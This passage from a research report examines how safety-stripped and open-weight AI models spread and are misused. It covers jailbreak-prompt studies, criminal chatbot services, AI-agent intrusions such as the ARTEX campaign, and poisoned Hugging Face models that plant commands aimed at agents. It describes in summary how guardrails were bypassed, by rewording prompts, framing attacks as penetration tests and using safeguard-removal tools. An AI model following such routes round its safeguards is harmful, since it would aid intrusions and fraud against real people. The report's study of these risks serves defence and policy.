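Payment companies then put pressure on the whole site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai was banning several kinds of sexual content in response. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. Its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, went further, announcing the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. This applied even to fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford.

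Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change that week. The payment companies explain the deadline, but they may not have been the only cause, because Civitai also cited new laws on deepfakes in the United States and Europe.

The site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is well above the Oxford count, but growth probably explains much of the difference. At December's rate of almost 2,400 new models a month, the number of "Celebrity" models would have risen from 34,439 to about 46,000 by late May.

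Some users had started saving models before the ban. They organised on Discord, a chat service, in early May, when Civitai first signalled changes. They saved models faster once it announced the removals. They put the models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website let people find a deleted model's new location.

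The reporter identified the copies using data from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded each deleted model's name, old address and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. The reporter entered these details on the lookup site and had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face by July 2025.

That is about a tenth of what Civitai removed. It is a minimum, because the reporter could find only copies the lookup site listed. The number also doesn't measure how often people used the reposted copies.

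Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a Hugging Face ban on content published without the consent of the people represented, but 404 Media found no rule explicitly prohibiting models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later reported that Hugging Face still hosted such models, including some of teenage celebrities, and that most appeared to come from the Civitai archive.

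### What pressure through payments can do

The payment companies got a quick result, unlike Civitai's own rule against requests. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that pressure from payment companies also led Tensor.Art, a similar service, to "temporarily" restrict pornographic models and models of celebrities.

This probably worked because the sites depend on card payments for everything they sell, whereas the models of real people brought in very little directly. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that creators of "Celebrity" models received a total of about $1,500 in tips. Ghosh and colleagues traced about $27,000 in payments for bounties of every kind over 14 months, though they note that some users paid each other unofficially.

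Volunteers who repost files for free and people who trade models privately don't have this weakness. 404 Media reported no comparable pressure on Hugging Face. The case suggests that payment companies can close a large public catalogue and make casual use harder, but can't recall the files. Civitai's users also had warning, since the company announced its first changes weeks before the full ban and let uploaders keep access for a short time afterwards.

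The method is also indiscriminate. The archived models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people could use for satire. Civitai had no way to keep models whose subjects had agreed, although it said it was working on standards for checking consent.

### How far the case applies to language models

Some of the same patterns apply to language models stripped of their safeguards. These models also spread through a few large sites, a small number of accounts do much of the uploading, and a deleted file can reappear under another name.

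An image adapter of a named person differs from a stripped language model mainly in having a narrow purpose and an identifiable subject. A host can ask whether that person agreed, and the person can ask for the adapter's removal. People might use the same stripped language model to write fiction, test a company's security or draft a fraudulent email, and a host couldn't tell which from the file's name.

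Models that imitate voices are closer to the image case because their titles also name the subject. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had removed several models of the Chinese president singing while leaving similar ones of Joe Biden. An outsider could spot this inconsistency by reading the titles, but would have to test each stripped language model to check whether a site treats those consistently.

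Harm from text is also harder for outside bodies to count. The Internet Watch Foundation has found chatbot services that invite users to act out the abuse of children, and it could assess the images on those services. But it can classify only photographs and images that look like photographs, so its totals would not include the same scenarios if a language model produced them purely as text.

Payment pressure would probably achieve less too. It could affect businesses that sell access to stripped language models, such as the service 10a Labs traced. But most people get the weights free from Hugging Face or Ollama, and cutting off a seller's card payments wouldn't remove those copies.

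Even image models may not stay easy to identify by name. Uploaders named their subjects on Civitai because they wanted others to find the files. Once they had a reason to hide the files, they used titles as uninformative as any language model's. The reporter could identify the copies only because two researchers had saved the original records before Civitai deleted the models.

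## How do instructions for misusing models spread?

People share jailbreak prompts, mainly for use against hosted models, and guides to altering open-weight models. Some also sell subscriptions to ready-made services, so the buyer needs neither a prompt nor a guide.

### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites for swapping prompts. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

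Most people who shared jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting and revising prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

The study's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of prompts with similar wording, not groups of people. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these stayed in circulation for 42 days on average. The 11 larger clusters averaged 208 days and reached more sources. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later, though from September 2023 the websites supplied more than 75% of jailbreak prompts. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The researchers think this delay was deliberate, because users trying to avoid detection had asked one another not to post the prompts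 publicly.

Counts of jailbreaks based on users' labels are imprecise. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) sorted 2,674 distinct prompts from the same project's data and found only 938 general-purpose jailbreaks. The others included role-play prompts with a single use, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and harmless text.

To see how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took 55 from the larger clusters and combined each with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy barred its models from answering. They tested three versions, from different dates, of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table shows how often the model answered.

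| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions covered legal opinions and political lobbying as well as crimes. For illegal activity alone, jailbreak prompts raised the March version's rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

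One of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak prompt added than the same question alone. It refused even simple arithmetic when one of the failed prompts was attached. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against such prompts. But the safeguard was brittle. Small changes to a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and one prompt from a smaller cluster still worked 86.7% of the time unchanged.

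### How long prompts last now

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) did a smaller study of the same kind, *PrompTrend*. Their software monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X, and they tested 198 attacks from January to May 2025 on nine commercial models. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. Attacks had carried over easily in 2023, when the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, a variant of LLaMA.

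Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 prompts over a year by relying on users' labels, while Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 over five months by using keywords and a language model to pick out posts. Because the methods and periods differ, the lower count doesn't show that people share fewer prompts. Gasmi and colleagues also published a snapshot, which can't show how long each attack kept working.

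The best recent evidence on how misuse instructions spread comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which examined 97,895 cybercrime forum threads that mention AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. The researchers used software to group the threads by topic, read about 3,200 closely, and later added data up to July 2026. Since late 2024, forum users have said that jailbreaks for the main chatbots are hard to find and usually work for a few days or a week. By 2026, the methods they shared were becoming more elaborate. Many users also said that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had weaker guardrails than American ones. These reports are users' impressions, not test results.

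Many people who try jailbreaks aren't criminals. In a survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that about a quarter had tried one. Similar numbers of them did it for entertainment, to explore the chatbot's limits, and to get information it had refused to give.

The operator of a hosted model can read publicly posted prompts as easily as anyone else, search its own records for them, and block them. It may not learn of a prompt that circulates in a private group until somebody uses it, and even then it can't tell from the prompt alone why that person wanted an answer.

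### Guides to altering open models

Instructions for misusing models seem to be a small part of what criminals post. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched three underground forums for the names of models known to have had their safeguards removed, and found 32 relevant listings among the 16,106 it collected. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a local application on such a model, for people who didn't want to pay for a criminal service.

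People share most of the available guidance openly, because altering models is also a legal hobby. Automated tools have shortened the instructions too. WXXI News describes an exchange that the AI security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. One user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another simply recommended a free public tool for removing them.

As jailbreaks for hosted models stopped lasting, Hughes and colleagues saw forum users turn to open models. Users began sharing well-established jailbreak prompts for models that run offline, which the researchers describe as "frozen in time". However, these models were slower, needed powerful hardware and generally gave much worse results.

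A developer can read a public guide and ask the site to remove it, but can't see who has followed it or change the copies people already have.

### Services for sale

In 2023 criminals began advertising chatbots that would write malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums using 145 terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 were real advertisements, covering 14 such services.

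The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. They read the source code where they could, and otherwise monitored network traffic or compared the output with that of known models. Many of the services turned out to be a thin layer over somebody else's model:

| Service | Price | Model behind it | Status by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Running |
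| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website shut down |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to the service | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Apparently a stripped variant of Llama 2 | Running |

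Lin and colleagues point out that even the most expensive service, at $199 a month, cost about half as much as a computer worm on sale for $399. But the worm was a finished product, while code written by a chatbot might not work.

The best-known service, WormGPT, cost €109 a month. The researchers traced 84 payments made to its two cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023, totalling $28,325. They also tried to buy access to WormGPT and two other services, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received it, and other customers complained of similar treatment. WormGPT's income is therefore evidence that people were willing to pay for such a tool, but not of how many received one.

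Lin and colleagues also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where users can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. They counted a chatbot as malicious if its description looked suspicious and it gave at least one usable answer to three requests for harmful material. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. Not all of this use was necessarily criminal, because people may have used the same chatbots for other things, such as sexual role-play.

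When a service passes requests to a hosted model, the model's operator sees the traffic but may not know who the buyers are. The operator can close the seller's account or withdraw the model. OpenAI's retirement of the two Davinci models in January 2024 ended three services, although Lin and colleagues don't suggest that this was its purpose. A seller who runs an open model with its safeguards removed doesn't depend on the developer for continued access, but still needs a website and a way to take payment.

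Most of the free chatbots stayed online after researchers reported them to the sites that hosted them. Poe asked for a list of names, and FlowGPT had not replied by the time the researchers submitted their paper. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. The researchers couldn't tell whether their reports had led to any of the removals.

### What came after WormGPT

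Hughes and colleagues are wary of what security companies publish about criminal AI. These companies have a commercial reason to present small experiments as a major trend, and they seldom release the data behind their reports.

Judging by the forums, the chatbots that followed WormGPT have had little success. Sellers kept advertising new criminal chatbots until late 2024, but discussion of them has declined since early that year. Most of the posts about them asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using these products to learn hacking or build working tools. When one widely reported service closed, people claiming to be its developers admitted that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

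By 2026, much of the trade was in access to ordinary products. Forum users resold accounts for the main chatbots, and scammers increasingly offered Claude subscriptions that didn't exist.

This evidence covers only forums that anyone can join. More professional groups may use private channels, and the malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub suggest that some tools are built outside these forums. Forum users might also keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues argue, however, that a tool that worked would probably have produced a visible market in add-ons and tutorials, as earlier criminal tools did.

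Another suggestion is to watch prices. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for an AI-generated nude image of any woman the customer chose. People pay for such images partly because guardrails make them hard to produce, so a change in the price could indicate whether the guardrails are working.

### Why a fix doesn't reach every copy

A developer can block a jailbreak prompt for every user of a hosted model, but the block, like any other patch, doesn't reach downloaded copies. A published prompt or guide that works on an open model therefore keeps working as long as someone has a copy of that model.

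An imperfect block on a hosted model can still be useful. Small changes in wording got past OpenAI's 2023 safeguard, but someone still had to make and test them. Hughes and colleagues argue that this kind of obstacle matters most to people who want to automate a crime, because they can't build a lasting business on a prompt that may fail within a week.

People who rely on an old open model are also at a disadvantage, because it falls further behind the newest ones. That protects others only for a while, since developers keep releasing better open models. The best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government and cited by WXXI News. A guide may need revision for each new model, but there is little to revise if it relies on an automated tool such as Weidmann's. Weidmann told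 NPR he is working to keep his tool available if hosting sites take down the models made with it.

### Whether to publish

Researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards have to decide how much to reveal. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that their work could help people misuse models, but thought it more important to inform developers and other researchers of the problem. They released their collection of jailbreak prompts and promised updates twice a year. Lin and colleagues published 182 jailbreak prompts they had recovered from malicious services and chatbots.

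Publication can help defenders who wouldn't receive a private report. Because the 2023 prompts worked on models from several companies, telling only OpenAI would have left the others vulnerable. The Discord users who asked one another to keep prompts off public sites evidently also thought publicity would help defenders.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyses about 104,000 chatbot conversations, sampled from 2.2 million, using measures such as vocabulary, readability and compressibility. Attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. In the one large dataset with dates over a long enough period, users' attempts didn't become more complex, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic. The researchers conclude that ordinary users rarely invent sophisticated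 attacks, and that academics who publish such attacks could upset a balance that currently favours defenders.

Their measure of a jailbreak is weak, however. They counted a conversation as successful if software rated both the user's words and the reply as toxic. This would include an exchange of insults and could miss a polite request for dangerous instructions. Toxicity fell most in June 2023, when Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts worked almost as well as before on GPT-3.5. Hughes and colleagues also saw more elaborate methods in 2026, which suggests that users' attacks can become more sophisticated. Creo and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary users copy academic attacks, although their warning depends on it.

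For hosted models, there is a good case for telling developers first. A private report gives the operator time to fix the problem before more people learn of it, and later publication lets other companies check their own models. This works only if someone acts on the report. Shen and colleagues notified four model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted their paper, LMSYS was the only developer that had acknowledged the report, and FlowGPT's security team was looking into it. Researchers can set a date after which they will publish even if no one responds, as is common in software security.

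Notifying the developer early achieves less with open-weight models, because the developer can improve only future releases. That strengthens the case for publishing that a safeguard fails and roughly what it costs to remove, while sharing the working method only with developers and researchers who need it to build better defences. Withholding the method matters most when it is new and non-experts couldn't work it out for themselves. If a free tool already removes the safeguard in minutes, withholding another description of how to do it protects very little.

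## What harm has been traced to these copies, and how much do they add?

Security companies have confirmed that attackers used models from DeepSeek, whose weights are public, to break into real organisations. Investigators did not report in any of the main cases that anyone had removed the model's safeguards. The evidence of harm is clearer for altered image models. Offenders have trained adapters on photographs of abused children and used them to make new images. For language models with their safeguards removed, the evidence is mostly criminal services, one extremist's claim, tests of what the models can do, and the number of models available.

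### Attacks on real organisations

The largest documented campaign began on 17 October 2026. Over 11 days, an espionage group with ties to China targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers among the targets. A person set the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, while AI agents decided which commands to run on the victims' networks.

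Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a program that a developer had published on GitHub in July for authorised security testing. ARTEX is a harness, which gives a language model tools, such as a command line, and a shared record of what the agents have found. It has no model of its own, so the group connected it mostly to DeepSeek, and also to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

CrowdStrike's report confirmed intrusions at nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. The company gave the news site CyberScoop an estimated figure of about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

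ARTEX stood out for its speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that hackers working by hand typically ran up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The methods were familiar. To get into one Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably not replaced since.

On 13 November the FBI warned that various groups had been using ARTEX since at least August. It said DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on attacker-controlled consoles. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Penetration testing means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find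 weaknesses.

Other ARTEX attacks provide less evidence about open weights. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that one attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted coding agent, to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks. Another group used ARTEX after compromising a backup service and targeted more than 2,250 of its customers. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the group could access all of them. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* mentions only attempted sign-ins, which fits better with the security company Huntress's count of at least 162 compromised customers. Neither account identifies the model used in that attack.

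DeepSeek did worse in a case uncovered earlier in the year by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a hacker who sent instructions over Telegram to an agent running mainly on DeepSeek. The agent searched for exposed systems, downloaded published attack code and tried it without further help. In one session it found 84 servers running a program with a serious known flaw. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed.

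None of the hacker's autonomous attacks succeeded. The same person also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. The targets were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the autonomous attacks show that a model can carry out every step of an attack and still fail to break in.

Unit 42 learned all this because the agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the hacker's entire operation. Researchers discovered another group of Chinese hackers, a startup of about ten people selling hacking tools, when they found its screenshots on a public shared drive. Outsiders who study downloaded models have no operator's records to search, so they often have to wait for an attacker to make a mistake, and careful attackers are probably missing from the record.

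TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, said that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used. It also compared only the number of attacks before and after, so other changes in the groups' staff or orders could account for part of the rise.

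### Whether anyone had altered DeepSeek

None of the accounts of Vapor Panda's campaign describes DeepSeek as altered. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* refers to "commercially available LLMs" (large language models). Going by the FBI's description, the attackers had little reason to alter the model, since they could get its help by presenting an attack as a test. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said DeepSeek had very weak guardrails against helping with hacking.

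It also isn't clear whose computers the model ran on, because DeepSeek both publishes weights and sells hosted access. Some ARTEX users certainly relied on hosted models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI services, then using the stolen keys to fund a search for more.

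In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. If that processing happened on DeepSeek's servers, the company could have seen the requests and closed the account. The campaign would then be an example of misuse of a hosted model with weak guardrails, not of a copy beyond its developer's reach.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda began using it nine days later. Copies and a commercial edition still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

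### Malware hidden in downloaded models

People who download altered models can become victims themselves. In November 2026 the security research group Malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five that carried malware or hidden instructions to install it. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times by 27 November. By 29 November the total had reached 2,807 and Hugging Face had removed all five, according to 黃's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

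The attackers used two of the five to exploit demand for stripped models. They first posted clean files advertised as uncensored and waited for people to download them. On 26 November they changed the settings that control how the model converses, so that each answer opened with a command. Anyone who ran it would unpack a Trojan hidden at the end of the model file. The Trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and reach cryptocurrency wallets.

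*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that chatting with the model didn't infect anyone unless they also ran the command. The other three repositories targeted AI agents that can run commands themselves. An agent that doesn't ask for permission could have fetched and run a malicious script without its owner doing anything.

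The number of downloads is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. Many of the 2,428 downloads may have happened before 26 November, when the files were still clean, and nobody has reported how many people ran the command. The scan could find only the kinds of tampering it checked for, so its rate of five repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, is a minimum for how common such files are.

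Download counts can also be fake. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and installed a program that stole data. The repository had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that somebody had inflated these figures to make the repository look trustworthy. Six other repositories used a similar installer, and one had "uncensored" in its name.

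Criminals hid malware in ordinary software long before this, and people can fall for it without downloading a stripped model. But variants make malware easier to disguise, because the people who download them expect files from strangers, under unfamiliar names, with little documentation. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that an earlier pair of malicious models apparently sat on Hugging Face for more than eight months before researchers noticed them. Those models, however, looked more like a test of a new method than an attempt to reach many people.

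### Services built on stripped models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* is the study that did most to connect stripped models with services people use. It identified the models behind 188 AI applications from seven online directories and concluded that 52 used models without safeguards. It found another 229 such applications on GitHub, most of which offered uncensored chat.

Much of the demand seems to be for sexual role-play. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If 14,000 paid, it would earn about $280,000 a month, ten times what WormGPT's buyers are known to have paid in total over about three months in 2023. The researchers count sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious uses, along with hacking and writing malware. Some of the role-play involves children, but much of it may be legal.

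The study's definition of "uncensored" is also broad, covering any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The researchers identified 11,598 such models and tested 84 at random. All 84 fitted the definition, so probably fewer than 4% of the full set were misclassified. But the study's most striking figure, more than 19 million downloads, is for an unmodified base model from Mistral AI.

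These figures show that people run businesses on models without safeguards, but they cover services on offer, not victims or completed crimes. The same is true of the 25% of GitHub applications that 10a Labs classed as malicious.

### A claim in an extremist chat room

Evidence of violent intent is weaker. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research what explosives it would take to destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found the claim, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News.

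If the claim is true, at least one sympathiser has tried using such a model to plan an attack. But the model's answer may have been wrong, and NPR reported no further step towards an attack. "Uncensored" could mean several things, from a model with its safeguards removed, running on the person's own computer, to a website that only advertised itself as uncensored. Ordinary chatbots aren't a safe baseline for comparison, since people have used them to plan mass violence despite their guardrails.

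Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, worries most about models encouraging their users. He told NPR that some stripped models responded enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb, and that this could lead an isolated person further into violence. A search engine can supply the same facts but doesn't praise the person looking for them. Hunter was describing the models' behaviour, not a study of how users respond.

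### What the models can do in tests

Tests can show what an attacker might achieve. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.AI released in August 2026. The model wrote working attack code for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on reporting by Transformer. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the test.

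The 12% measures skill, while full compliance measures only willingness. A model that always agrees to write attack code may still fail most of the time. Known flaws are also less dangerous than unknown ones, because people who install updates promptly are usually protected. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which is a reason to have the test repeated independently.

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, got dangerous answers from a model without altering its weights. Its researchers jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and CBS News reports that the model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, along with other dangerous material that nobody had asked for. The process took a week. The CBS account doesn't say that anyone qualified checked whether the instructions would work, and a chatbot can write a convincing recipe that fails.

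How much an open model adds depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. On that estimate, if a cyber ability first appears in a closed model in January, anyone could download an open model with the same ability by the summer.

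Cost can delay hackers' use of a model after its release. At the time of NDTV's article, TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is more capable than DeepSeek's models. TeamT5's researchers thought K3 was too expensive for hackers to run.

In biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), who had novices attempt laboratory work with or without AI models. They found no significant difference on their main measure of success. This weakens the argument that a chatbot can easily turn a beginner into a competent biologist. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, or a larger one for people with training, and later models may help more than the mid-2025 models used in the trial.

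### Working out what a copy adds

An attack that involves an open model isn't necessarily an attack that the model made possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to estimate marginal risk in six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would use an open model, how, and against whom.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
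3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A review of published research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse found too little evidence to say what open models added. The attacks of 2026 provide more evidence. The table compares the means available to an experienced group, like Vapor Panda, that wants to break into many organisations.

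| What attackers use | Documented example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools and published attack code | Three successful attacks in the Unit 42 case, out of more than 460 systems targeted | A person has to carry out the steps |
| A hosted closed model | Claude Code, used with ARTEX against South Korean banks | Guardrails take effort to bypass, and the operator can close accounts |
| DeepSeek, with no reported alteration | Vapor Panda's campaign | Cost of computing |
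| A safety-stripped model | None in these cases | Cost of computing, and possibly some loss of quality |

The risk was already considerable. Vapor Panda had been spying on governments and companies since 2021, and CrowdStrike first saw it use AI tools for intrusions in its 2026 campaign. Defences also had obvious gaps, such as the old keys in the Greek case.

AI then added speed and scale. It is harder to show that the open weights themselves added anything. The attackers in South Korea used a closed model, and another group of Chinese hackers used ChatGPT to help build a tool for decrypting stolen messages. Much of the same work would probably still have been possible if DeepSeek had sold hosted access with equally weak guardrails and never released any weights.

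Ding and Anderson note in Business Standard that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change the settings. No company can then cut the hackers off in the middle of a campaign. This advantage is greater for attackers who can't get past the guardrails of Western models. Li says those guardrails take much more effort to bypass than DeepSeek's.

Removing the safeguards adds least in this case because the attackers could already get DeepSeek to comply. It would add more if they used a model that usually refuses, since the models with their safeguards removed in Sokhansanj's tests complied far more often than the unaltered ones.

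Defenders can counter some of the added risk without knowing which model an attacker has. CrowdStrike recommends replacing old keys and updating systems connected to the internet. The FBI noted that ARTEX produces a lot of traffic, which may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

The result would differ for other threats. For fraud and phishing, a closed model is often a good substitute, as the people claiming to be behind one criminal chatbot conceded. But an image adapter trained on a particular child gives an offender something a search engine can't provide and a moderated service should refuse to.

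The risk these copies add also changes over time, because it depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive work. When companies restrict their best hosted models in this way, an open model of similar ability would add more risk than if anyone could buy access to the closed one.

### The argument over openness

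The companies that signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, imitate and respond to attacks. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei published his doubts about safeguards days later, but they concern a narrower point. Each side has money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

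Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in after Claude's guardrails had blocked its work, which supports the letter's argument about defence. CBS News doesn't suggest that these models had been stripped of their safeguards, so the case is better evidence for open weights than for removing safeguards. The agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI, so the case also casts some doubt on the idea that closed models are the safe option.

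Vetted access to closed models, such as Anthropic gives for Mythos Preview, could meet some of the same need. But the developer would decide who qualifies, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. Security researchers told NPR that defenders who use the best closed models may still have an advantage over attackers with open ones. If so, a gap of several months between closed and open models gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, provided they have access to the closed ones.

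Security companies tend to stress the danger. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that open-weight models are approaching the frontier and have no protections, which naturally attracts malicious users. Many of these models do refuse harmful requests as released, so his claim about protections goes too far, but it is closer to the truth for copies whose protections someone has removed. CrowdStrike sells defences against the attacks Kurtz describes, although its evidence on Vapor Panda is much more specific than most warnings of this kind.

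People who make stripped models see them as tools. Weidmann, whose software automates the stripping, compared AI to a search engine and told NPR that criminal use comes with any tool. He objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

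Nobody can check that last claim, because models on private computers leave no public record of use. Researchers do need such models for some work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said they can help with security research and catching criminals, and Hunter said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. The comparison with a search engine is fairly good for a model that only answers questions, but weaker for one connected to a harness, which can carry out an attack as well as describe it.

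Outside experts disagree about whether the benefits of giving away stripped models justify the risks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, sees clear risks but accepts that professionals can use the models to investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi wants people to look for ways to customise models without removing all their safeguards. Such a model might have helped Hugging Face analyse the attackers' code while still refusing to help build a bomb. But if its weights were public, someone could remove the remaining safeguards too.

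## Can a developer find out what has been made from its model?

The number of published variants a developer can find depends on how it searches. The easiest sources to check are download counts and the labels on model hubs. Provenance tests, which use statistics to judge whether one model derives from another, can find unlabelled variants. Internet scans and investigators' reports sometimes reveal machines running these variants.

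### Downloads and declared parents

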